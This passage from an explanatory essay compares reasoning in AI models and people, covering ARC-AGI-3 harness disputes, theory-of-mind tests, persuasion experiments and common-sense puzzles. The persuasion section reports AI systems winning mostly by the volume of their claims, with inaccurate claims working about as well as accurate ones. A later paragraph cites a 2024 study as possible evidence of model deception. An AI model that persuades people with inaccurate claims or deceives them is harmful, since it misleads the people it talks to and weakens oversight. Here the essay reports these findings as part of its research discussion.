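The foundation also says that a model's reasoning is tied to what it knows in a way that human reasoning is not. In its view, reasoning models work well where the base model has plenty of knowledge and a computer can check the answers. That contrast is too sharp, because people also reason better about familiar things. Most adults fail an abstract logic puzzle about letters and numbers on cards, but many solve a puzzle with the same structure about who is old enough to drink beer. Still, people can often manage with much less familiarity than a model needs.

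### Games without instructions

The third test, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. A player might press a key, see a block slide until it hits a wall, notice an empty outline of the same shape, and guess that the block belongs there. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The game waits between moves, so quick reflexes don't help.

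The foundation scores each level by comparing the number of actions the model took with a human baseline, which is roughly the median among the people who completed that level on their first try:

level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 20, it scores 25 percent for the level. The test ends the attempt at five times the baseline. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A model that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15, or 40 percent.

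Squaring the ratio penalises a model that tries everything until something works. But only actions count, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. The foundation chose this measure because it can count actions in the same way for people and machines.

At the benchmark's release, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. The foundation contrasted this with its finding that humans can solve 100 percent of the games. That figure describes people as a group, since ten members of the public tried each game and the foundation used a game only if at least two of them finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48 percent. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, and the estimate accompanies its results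 on the easier public games, but a model could match an ordinary person with a score well below 100 percent.

### One model, two scores

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in July 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent two weeks later. In September the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another. A harness is the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions during a test.

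ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. The "Provider Adapter" also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the conversation when it becomes too long.

OpenAI had argued for such a change in July. Its staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which they credited with solving open problems in mathematics, could hardly play these games. They found that the harness the foundation then used discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

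OpenAI changed both settings and ran Sol on the 25 public games. Its score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that the low scores were due more to the harness than to the model. According to The Decoder, the foundation replied that using a standard harness, without each company's special settings, makes the comparison fair.

The foundation has other reasons to distrust harnesses. Outside researchers built one for a few of the public games, and the foundation then tried it on the rest. On a variant of one game, the harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent. On another game, the model scored 0 with or without it. A score achieved with such a harness may reflect its designers' cleverness. The adapter in the Astra tests was different because it gave the model general features for managing its memory rather than a strategy for the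 games.

### Reasoning or memory

The foundation also ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

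Raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to maximum added 45 points with the standard harness but made little difference with the adapter. With the adapter and effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points more than it did at maximum effort in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on a technology news site, concludes that the scaffolding clearly mattered more than the reasoning setting.

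That is right about the setting, but it doesn't show that reasoning is unimportant. A model with its effort set to none can still reason in its replies, and the text of those replies builds up over a long game. This may also explain why Astra did better in the standard harness with effort set to none than with it set to low. If Astra reasoned in visible notes, the harness would have kept them.

The most natural explanation of the table is that extra effort was making up for lost memory. A model that loses its plan has to work it out again before each move, and more effort helps it do so. Keeping the plan avoids this repeated work. When Astra solved a game at the same effort level with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49 percent fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times faster.

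So nearly all of the 37 points between Astra's two best scores come from memory management. But the adapter preserves the model's own reasoning, and a weaker reasoner benefits less from it. Even with similar memory settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3 percent, on games that the foundation considers easier than the hidden ones. Astra also scored 55 points more than Sol when both used the standard harness, so a better harness cannot explain that gap.

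Practice might explain some of the improvement. The foundation deliberately made the hidden games unlike the public ones, but its report on Astra does not discuss whether OpenAI had trained the model on similar games. Without that information, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from reasoning that would work on any problem.

There is a good case for each harness. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) listed memory among the abilities the new games would test, and deciding what to write down is part of using memory well. The foundation also thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. But the people who set the human baseline could remember their reasoning from one key press to the next. The adapter is therefore fairer for comparisons with people, though the standard harness is fairer for comparing companies.

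The distinction may not last. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper notes that chains of thought began as a technique outside researchers applied to models, until OpenAI built it into o1. It predicts that the best ideas from harnesses will move into models in the same way. Newer models already do better with the standard harness. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with it and 100 percent with the adapter, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2 percent.

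### What Astra's score measures

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had wrongly expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games they could finish. Greg Kamradt, its president, wrote in a statement on OpenAI's launch page that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

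He was speaking only about the benchmark. The foundation says that Astra represents meaningful progress but that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks. Faisal reports that the foundation's next test, planned for early 2027, will require new ideas. The foundation has said openly that it is measuring a gap that will keep changing, though replacing each test as soon as a model passes it can look like raising the standard unfairly.

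Astra met one part of Chollet's standard, since it learned unfamiliar games from less experience of them than most people needed. The score doesn't account for whatever practice the model had before the test or for the cost of running it. The run in which Astra scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

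Few people would call a mind human-like if it couldn't learn something new from a little experience. But the designers kept language and culture out of the games, so even a perfect score is little evidence of how well a model understands a conversation. The scores also don't show whether a model that learns a game will still know it a week later.

### Thinking time in people and models

Astra played the games at a human level, but not always the way a person would. Part of its method, which few people would use, was to write compact notes in its own algebra, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", alongside the coordinates of the controls.

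Psychologists often study thinking by measuring how long it takes. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning models wrote more tokens in their chains of thought on problems that took people longer. Fedorenko, who co-wrote much of the research on language and the brain, led the team, according to MIT News.

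The study covered seven tasks: arithmetic in numbers, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relations between things, intuitive problems and ARC grid puzzles. The team's released data cover six reasoning models that anyone can download, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports correlations between chain length and human time ranging from 0.34 to 0.89. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 would mean no such relation. Squaring the correlations shows that chain length accounts for about 12 percent of the variation in human time at the low end and 79 percent at the high end. The match also held between tasks, so the kinds of problem that took people longest tended to get the longest chains.

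Question length could explain why human response times track the length of models' reasoning chains, since longer questions take longer to read and also lead to longer answers. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested this with a task where people and models chose between possible explanations. People took longer on longer questions, with a correlation of 0.67, but the length of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning chains still correlated with human times after controlling for question length.

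These results show that problems that are hard for people tend to be hard for reasoning models too. This wasn't inevitable, since a pocket calculator takes no noticeable extra time on a sum that would take a person a minute.

The correlation cannot show that people and models solve the problems in the same way. Journey times on foot and by car also correlate, because both depend on the distance. A person and a model could likewise take completely different steps but both need more of them for harder problems. The psychologist Marin Dujmović raised this objection, and de Varda and colleagues replied that the match still needs an explanation. Other critics doubt that the length of a chain measures thinking, since the words a model writes may not record the work it does. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing a model's reasoning effort did not change how closely the length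 of its chains matched human times. The match may therefore depend more on the problems than on how much the model reasons about them.

Some evidence also suggests that reasoning affects how models handle uncertainty. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, gave people and models a task that required gathering evidence and then making a decision. Extended reasoning improved the models' performance more than anything else and made them much better at drawing conclusions from the evidence they had.

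### When to give up

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared successful and failed attempts at the same ARC puzzle in de Varda's data and found a difference that the correlations had hidden. People's successful attempts lasted about 27 percent longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones.

Some of the people who failed seem to have given up. In the quickest quarter of failed attempts, the typical person made 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. Failed attempts at the ARC-AGI-3 games were also shorter than successful ones, with medians of 5.9 and 8.1 minutes in the foundation's own records. By contrast, the models kept writing, and their failed attempts at the ARC puzzles contained more words such as "wait" and "hmm" than successful attempts of the same length.

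Wang found a similar pattern in the intuitive problems. In the task about relations, successful attempts were longer for people, and for the models when Wang analysed them separately, though each model made only five to eight mistakes. The data also contain only one attempt by each model at each puzzle, so Wang had to compare different models on the same puzzle and could not check whether a single model writes more when it gets the puzzle wrong.

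## Theory of mind: working out what others believe

Questions about what other people believe often have definite answers, so researchers can measure whether more reasoning helps a model answer them. They are also a good test of transfer, since people use a separate brain network to answer them. The best models now pass the classic tests almost without error. On harder tests, some reasoning usually helps, but a lot may not. Researchers disagree about whether passing these tests shows that a model has a theory of mind.

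### Sally, Anne and the marble

The best-known test is a story for children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is out, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look for her marble when she comes back.

Sally will look in the basket. To get this right, you have to set aside your own knowledge that the marble is in the box and answer from what she believes. Psychologists call this a first-order question because it concerns one person's belief about the world. Children usually begin to answer it correctly at about age four.

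A second-order question concerns a belief about a belief. Suppose Sally watches through the keyhole as Anne moves the marble, and Anne doesn't notice. Sally will now look in the box. But where does Anne expect her to look? You have to keep three things apart:

1. The marble is in the box.
2. Sally believes that it is in the box.
3. Anne believes that Sally believes it is in the basket.

So Anne expects Sally to go to the basket.

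A simple rule can produce the right answer without a theory of mind. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" solves the first story without any notion of belief. An even cruder rule, always answering with the first hiding place, also works. It fails if Sally watches the move, so researchers often mix such true-belief stories in with the false-belief ones.

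### The argument of 2023

Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford University, tested OpenAI's models on various false-belief stories and reported that the newer models passed. He found that by June 2023, GPT-4 did as well as six-year-old children. Nobody had programmed a theory of mind into the model, and he suggested that the ability had emerged as a by-product of learning to write better text.

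Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, replied that small changes to the stories made GPT-3.5 give wrong answers. In one altered story, the mislabelled container was transparent, so the character could see what was in it. In another, the character could not read the label. These changes seem trivial to a person, so Ullman suspected that the standard stories were in the model's training data and that it had memorized the answers.

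The philosopher Justin Tiehen recounts this dispute and some of what followed in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026). In 2024, Winnie Street and colleagues reported that GPT-4 answered 93 percent of sixth-order questions correctly, compared with 82 percent for adults. These questions nest six mental states inside one another, which almost never happens in ordinary life. People probably get them wrong because they lose track of the nesting, not because they misunderstand other people. A model can access the whole text while answering, and could outscore people for that reason alone.

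### Nine models and three tests

All of this came before the models trained to reason. To find out whether that training helps, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared five reasoning models with four ordinary ones on three sets of multiple-choice questions:

- HiToM has stories in which several people move an object and leave the room one after another, and some of them deceive the others. The easiest questions ask where the object really is. The hardest are fourth-order, such as where Ann thinks Ben thinks Cara thinks Dan thinks it is.
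- ToMATO uses conversations. In one, a man presses a friend about his money troubles, and the question is how he feels as he says a particular line.
- ToMBench has short everyday stories about beliefs, wishes, emotions and intentions. One question asks why a manager nodded to an employee who was walking past his office.

The scores were as follows. Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, appears twice at each size because users can switch its reasoning on and off.

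| Model | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.7% | 82.2% | 79.7% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 54.7% | 79.2% | 80.3% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 74.7% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.4% | 78.2% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 54.9% | 74.9% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 55.8% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 48.1% | 64.8% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 58.6% | 73.2% | 75.4% |
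| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 68.0% | 71.4% | 77.5% |

Within each family, the reasoning models did better on ToMBench and worse on ToMATO, though some of the gaps are tiny. There is no such pattern on HiToM. The Qwen pairs are the fairest comparison, because the parameters are the same with reasoning on or off. With reasoning on, the smaller Qwen model scored about 8 points lower and the larger one about 9 points higher.

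R1's poor result on HiToM comes from the more deeply nested questions. It beat V3 by 76 percent to 65 on first-order questions, but scored 20 percent to V3's 61 on fourth-order questions.

Gong and colleagues then varied how much the models reasoned. On HiToM, o3 scored 83.8 percent at its lowest effort setting and 69.3 percent at its highest. The setting made little difference on the other two tests. The researchers conclude that long deliberation harms this kind of reasoning. They argue that a model can check its intermediate steps in mathematics but has less to check against in a story about beliefs, so it may move away from a good first answer.

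Gong and colleagues also removed the answer options from HiToM and let the models name a place. R1's score rose from 54.9 to 69.1 percent. The smaller Qwen model's score rose from 48.1 to 62.9 with reasoning but fell from 55.7 to 51.0 without it. When they read the chains of thought, they found that the reasoning models went through the options looking for one they could justify, instead of following the story to its end. A model might pick a plausible place this way without working out who saw what.

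### Running out of room

The claim that more reasoning does harm may be flawed, because many of R1's wrong answers on HiToM may have been cut off before R1 named a place. Gong and colleagues capped each answer at 2,048 tokens wherever a model's settings allowed it. English text averages very roughly four or five characters a token, so the cap is about 8,000 to 10,000 characters, and R1's wrong answers form a large cluster at that length. The paper reports no check for cut-off answers.

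The cap would explain some of the other results too. When the researchers stopped the smaller Qwen model after 1,500 tokens of reasoning and made it answer, it scored 70.6 percent on HiToM instead of 48.1. They take this as evidence that further reasoning does harm, but the score would also rise if, without the early stop, the cap had cut the model off while it was heading for the right answer. In another experiment, they stopped a Qwen model trained on R1's chains of thought once it had written "wait" a few times and made it answer. Its HiToM score rose from 57.1 to 70.1 percent, which could again be because it now gave an answer at all. The cap could even explain o3's decline, if it covered that model's hidden reasoning.

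The cap on answer length is a less likely explanation for the ToMATO results, where R1's errors were less concentrated in very long answers and the reasoning models still scored lower. The models also improved when the answer options were removed, which suggests a bad reasoning habit and not only a lack of space. However, a model with no options to discuss may write less and so be less likely to reach the cap.

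Gong and colleagues have not established that extra reasoning damages mentalising, because the link between long answers and wrong ones is weak evidence. Hard questions take longer and go wrong more often, so long answers would be less accurate even if the extra reasoning helped. The link is also not limited to questions about people, since Wang found that failed attempts at ARC puzzles were longer too. But if reasoning helped with mentalising as much as it helps with mathematics, at least the larger models should have benefited on all three tests, and they did not.

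### Ullman's changes, tried again

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) report a more favourable result in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They tested GPT-5, R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude, running Claude both with and without reasoning. Some of their tests came from a 2023 study in which most language models had done worse than children aged seven to ten. This time every model got full marks on the first-order Sally and Anne stories, and only Grok-3-mini lost marks on the second-order ones.

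The researchers also wrote new stories on Ullman's principles, because newer models could have read his originals in training. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and writes a label on it himself. Then he looks at the box and reads "nike shoes". With reasoning off, Claude answered that Jake would believe the box held shoes, because the label would override his memory. It corrected itself when the researchers asked why, and with reasoning on it answered correctly the first time.

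The models answered 14 questions about the altered stories, earning one point for a right answer with a sound explanation and half a point for a near miss. Claude scored 10 points with reasoning and 7 without, while the other reasoning models scored between 9 and 9.5. The test is small, but the comparison between the two versions of Claude is fairly direct.

De Haan and colleagues conclude that Claude already had most of its mentalising ability without reasoning, since it could often reach the right answer after a nudge. They think reasoning made that ability more reliable rather than adding a new kind of mentalising. This fits the view that reinforcement learning mainly helps models find answers already within their reach.

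There were two stories that no model fully solved. In the harder one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school. While he is away, Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. When Adu comes back into the room, where will he look? Every model chose the chest, but the flower is in plain view, so Adu would see it as soon as he looked round. Claude's reasoning summary described the story as a classic false-belief task.

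The researchers suggest that the models failed because they cannot picture the room. A simpler explanation is that the story is so similar to Sally and Anne that the models gave the usual answer. People might not find the question easy either, since some would presumably say that Adu looks at the chest first. The paper gives no human scores for it.

Reasoning may also have caused Claude to misread one story about sarcasm. A boy is cleaning the kitchen when a packet of flour falls out of a cupboard and bursts. His father walks in and remarks on how clean it all is. With reasoning on, Claude considered sarcasm but decided that the father had not yet noticed the flour. With reasoning off, it identified the sarcasm and got full marks. One story is weak evidence, but this is the kind of error that Gong and colleagues describe, in which a model abandons a good first impression after further reasoning.

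### Which comparison to make

De Haan and colleagues support their case with benchmark scores from *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025), which they read as showing that reasoning models do better on the whole. Kim and colleagues had concluded from the same scores that reasoning models do not consistently beat ordinary ones.

The difference lies mostly in what they compare the reasoning models with. One of the benchmarks, FANToM, uses conversations that people join and leave, so that some of them miss things the others hear. A model gets credit only if it answers every question about a conversation correctly. GPT-4o did this for 11.1 percent of conversations and o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, for 44.4 percent. But GPT-4o reached 40.7 percent when Kim and colleagues asked it to write a chain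 of thought first. De Haan and colleagues leave that result out of their table.

Gong and colleagues found the same thing on HiToM, where asking for a chain of thought raised DeepSeek-V3's score by about 6 points and the larger Qwen model's, with its reasoning mode off, by about 12. Across the studies, some reasoning is better than none, but whether training a model to reason at length adds much more depends on the test. On MMToM-QA, which has questions about people searching a house for something, o1 scored about 76 percent, compared with 56 for GPT-4o with a chain of thought. On FANToM, o1 did worse than GPT-4o with a chain of thought at every effort setting.

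The scores from Kim and colleagues also contain a warning about what "better" means. They gave o3-mini, a small reasoning model, rewritten versions of the Sally and Anne story, half with false beliefs and half with true ones:

| o3-mini's reasoning effort | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

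The true-belief scores suggest that, with more effort, the model became more likely to see a false belief whether or not there was one. Its almost perfect scores on the false-belief stories may therefore overstate how well it works out what others believe. A person who can explain why Sally is mistaken usually also gets it right when Sally has watched the whole thing. The larger o1 had the same imbalance at high effort, scoring 97 percent on false beliefs and 49 percent on true ones, though its true-belief score rose with effort. Newer models may have made the same mistake on the flower story.

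### Searching over someone's beliefs

Kim and colleagues, including Tenenbaum, designed a different kind of reasoning for these questions, called thought tracing, which searches over possible beliefs. A search normally needs some way to tell good branches from bad ones, but a story about people doesn't provide a score for each branch. Thought tracing instead judges each guess about a character's beliefs by how likely it makes her next action.

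The idea comes from Bayes' rule, which says how to revise the probability of a guess when new evidence arrives:

new probability ∝ old probability × probability of the evidence if the guess is true

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the last step is to scale the results until they add up to 1.

Suppose we do not know whether Sally saw Anne move the marble. If she did, she believes it is in the box, and if not, she believes it is in the basket. We start with a probability of 0.5 for each belief. Sally then comes in and walks towards the basket. The probability that she would do this is, say, 0.9 if she believes the marble is in the basket and 0.1 if she believes it is in the box.

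- Basket: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
- Box: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

Dividing each by the total of 0.50 gives 0.9 for the basket and 0.1 for the box. Then Sally stops and glances at the box. She would have little reason to do this if she thought the marble was in the basket, so we give the glance a probability of 0.1 in that case. If she knew the marble was in the box, and was perhaps teasing Anne, we give it 0.5. The products are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the basket and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for the box, so the probability that she believes the marble is in the basket falls to 0.09 ÷ 0.14, or about 0.64.

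Thought tracing does something similar in words, with a language model supplying every judgment:

1. The model divides the story into what happens and what the character does, and writes down what she could perceive at each point.
2. It proposes four guesses about what she is thinking.
3. At each new event, it updates every guess to take account of what she has just perceived.
4. When she acts, it rates how likely the action would be under each guess, on a six-point scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". A program turns the ratings into weights.
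5. If one or two guesses have nearly all the weight, the program drops weak ones and copies strong ones. If the guesses become too alike, the model rephrases them.
6. The model summarises the surviving guesses and adds the summary to the story, and then it answers the question.

This only approximates the Bayesian calculation, because the ratings are a language model's estimates and the method does not keep exact probabilities. Thought tracing still raised GPT-4o's score on the rewritten Sally and Anne stories from 59.5 percent to 76.0, compared with 67.0 with an ordinary chain of thought and 73.0 for o1 at high effort. On FANToM, thought tracing followed by a chain of thought brought GPT-4o to 54.7 percent, higher than any reasoning model in the study. But Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, did slightly worse on MMToM-QA with thought tracing alone.

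The simplest step, recording what the character could perceive, was the most useful. When Kim and colleagues removed it, GPT-4o lost 16 points on the Sally and Anne stories and 17 on FANToM. They infer that language models tend not to work out who saw what unless made to. Reasoning about beliefs therefore seems to depend less on how much a model writes than on whether it works out early who saw what.

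The method did not fix one odd mistake. If a person searching a house keeps finding a plate and leaving it where it is, she is probably not looking for a plate. The models often guessed that she was, because the plate kept appearing in the story.

### Finding out what someone wants

In all these tests, the model reads about people but doesn't interact with them. In life, you often have to talk to somebody to find out what they think, so that you can act on it. Moore and colleagues built a task that requires this. It extends a game from *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), in which one player tries to persuade another to choose one of three policy proposals.

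The game has the same structure as persuading a friend to choose a restaurant by telling her only some of what you know. You want her to choose the Thai restaurant, but she leans towards the Italian. She would choose the Thai if she learned that the Italian has become expensive and that the Thai has a garden. But if you told her everything, she would choose the Indian, which is even cheaper and has a bigger garden. To decide what to tell her and what to withhold, you must know what she has already heard and that she cares about prices and gardens.

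In the first experiment, the other player was a simple program. It changed its choice only when new facts made a proposal better by its own preferences, so flattery and eloquence had no effect. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information. The persuader could see the program's information and preferences in one condition, and had to ask about or infer them in the other.

OpenAI's o3 excelled when it could see this information and did no better than chance when it could not. People did moderately well in both conditions. So o3 could use facts about another mind to choose its words, but it failed to collect those facts and plan around them. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 shows no evidence of human-like "planning theory of mind".

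Noticing that you don't yet know what someone wants is a large part of understanding people, so o3's failure to ask suggests a weakness in understanding minds. It could also be a failure to plan the conversation, since developers train models mostly to answer questions, and a model with that habit might start arguing when it should ask. The comparison with people shows that the failure is unlike a human one. However, o3 dates from early 2025, and later models may have learned to ask.

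The second and third experiments replaced the program with real people, who first played someone with assigned values and then acted as themselves. o3 was better than human persuaders at persuading these people, clearly so when it could see what they knew and wanted, even though it had been unable to find out what the simple program wanted.

### Persuasion by volume

The largest study of this kind used newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system, and rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about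 eight hours and could win £1,000.

The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did. The AI systems beat the debaters by 4.6 points and professional fundraisers by 5.9 points. In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The fundraisers, whose firm had worked for the charity for years, raised donations by 6.6 pence per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3 pence.

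The researchers traced most of the AI systems' advantage to how much they wrote, so changing minds this well doesn't necessarily require understanding them. The AI systems wrote 294 words a message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human length and speed, its lead over the debaters, who by then had trained against the AI, shrank from 4.1 points to zero. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

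A persuader can present many facts without knowing what the listener believes, and the researchers had instructed the AI systems to persuade by providing information. The human persuaders said they had relied mainly on stories, the other person's values or open questions in 71 percent of their conversations, but these conversations were not measurably more persuasive than the ones built on facts. Text chats with strangers about public policy therefore seem to be a poor test of how well either people or AI systems work out what others believe.

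The result does not show that the models lack theory of mind. When held to human length and speed, the AI still equalled some of the best debaters in the world, which volume alone cannot explain. The people asked to donate rated Claude as more empathetic than the fundraisers, though this may reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

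Influencing people therefore doesn't always require mentalising. An advertiser, for example, can use a poster to sell soap to people they know nothing about. Mentalising matters more when different people need to hear different things. A teacher has to find out which mistaken idea led to a pupil's wrong answer, and a negotiator has to find out what the other side could accept. People use much of their intelligence for tasks like these, so it is hard to see how a system could be human-like without mentalising.

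### Passing by another route

Ullman's second argument in 2023 does not depend on how well machines score. A child's success on the Sally and Anne test is evidence of a theory of mind only because of what we assume about how children's minds work. A machine might pass by some other mechanism, even on stories it has never seen.

Tiehen proposes a possible mechanism, starting from the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies how we learn about causes. Church records from Murcia in Spain, covering 1600 to 1836, show that rain was 71 percent more likely on a day if the church had held prayers for rain in the previous month. Prayer did not cause the rain. People prayed during droughts, and long dry spells in that region tend to lead to rain. We cannot work out from the records of prayer and rain alone whether prayer causes rain or drought leads to both. Pearl argues that to find out,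 a learner must already have some assumptions about causes. He holds that standard language models start with none and so can learn only correlations.

According to the leading account in psychology, a theory of mind is a theory about causes. We infer hidden beliefs and wishes because they explain what people do. Tiehen concludes that if language models cannot grasp causes, they cannot have such a theory. They pass the tests because the words for mental states appear in the text. In "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", the word "pain" is as visible as the word "crying". A model can learn how such words go together without needing to infer anything hidden.

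Tiehen also argues from behaviour. People constantly use their understanding of others to ask for help, to bargain and sometimes to lie. A model with the same understanding should do so too in pursuit of its goals, but Tiehen finds little sign of this outside the tests. He grants that regular deception by models would count strongly against his view, and mentions a 2024 study by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues as possible evidence of such deception.

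The argument has weak points. Tiehen takes Pearl's claim about language models as a premise, though he acknowledges that researchers dispute it. Text also contains more information about causes than a table of prayers and rainfall does. It often states the cause outright, and it includes many reports of people doing something to see what happens, such as telling a friend the truth and watching her calm down. In reinforcement learning, the model itself acts and receives a reward that depends on what it did, although the rewards for mathematics teach it little about people. Finally, a model that does not scheme or plead may understand minds but lack a motive to do either.

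Functionalists reply that a mental ability is whatever does a certain job, so a system that does the whole job has the ability, no matter how it works, what it is made of or how it acquired the ability. De Haan and colleagues similarly treat acting as if one had a skill as the same thing as having it, a view they trace to Alan Turing. But they do not think any passing score is enough. They consider Ullman's altered stories a fair objection, because a system that fails them does not act as if it had the skill.

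Tiehen is closer to this position than he may seem. He defines mental states by their causes and effects, as many functionalists do, and he allows that a machine with the right causal assumptions built in could have a theory of mind. The disagreement is about whether learned associations between words are enough for a theory of mind, and experiments can help to settle that. If associations are all a model has, it should do well where a situation resembles many others in its training data and badly where it has to find out something new about a particular person. The model o3 behaved this way with the program that answered only when asked. If a model succeeded at such tasks with many different partners, and also correctly identified when Sally was right, Tiehen's argument would explain much less.

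## Common sense: questions people answer without effort

In February 2026 a question spread across social media: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? They have to drive, because the car has to be there. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Model Says Walk*.

### What you have to notice first

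Somebody who gets this right must have noticed a few things, probably without putting them into words:

1. The purpose of the trip is a clean car.
2. The washing happens at the car wash, so the car has to be there.
3. The car is presumably at home.
4. Walking would leave it there.

After that there is nothing left to work out. But the question mentions only the purpose and the distance, and a model that starts from the distance can reach the wrong answer through correct steps. Fifty metres takes less than a minute on foot, starting and parking a car takes longer, and walking saves fuel. Checking these steps would not reveal the mistake, because the model made it earlier, when it took the question to be about the quickest way for a person to travel. Common sense is therefore a hard case for anyone who expects better reasoning to supply the rest of intelligence.

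The AI company Opper put the question to 53 models, as its tester felix089 reported in *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*. Eleven models got it right on a single try, but only five were consistently right over ten tries. OpenAI's GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the bare question 20 times, with a distance of 100 metres, and it never said to drive. Users who switched reasoning on reported mixed results. Sonnet 4.5 said to drive, while GPT-5.2 said to walk even at a high reasoning setting, though these were single answers. In a later poll of 35 models, Opper AI's *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 chose walking and 12 chose driving.

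We learn little from a correct answer to one such question, because a model that tends to recommend the car would also get it right. Researchers faced this problem long before chatbots.

### Winograd schemas

In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test of common sense made of paired sentences, called Winograd schemas after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In the best-known example, a program has to say what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." The answer is the trophy, but if you change "big" to "small", the answer becomes the suitcase. A program cannot get both right by always choosing the first noun. It seems to need to know that things go inside suitcases, and that a large thing does not fit in a small one.

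At a contest in 2016, the best program scored 58 percent. By 2019, language models scored above 90 percent, about as well as people. Researchers also found that word associations gave away some of the answers, so they built a much larger set called WinoGrande and tried to filter out such questions. Language models then came close to human scores on that set too. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a 2022 review by Davis, Morgenstern, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and others, accepts that machines had beaten the test, but not that they had common sense.

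### One fact changed

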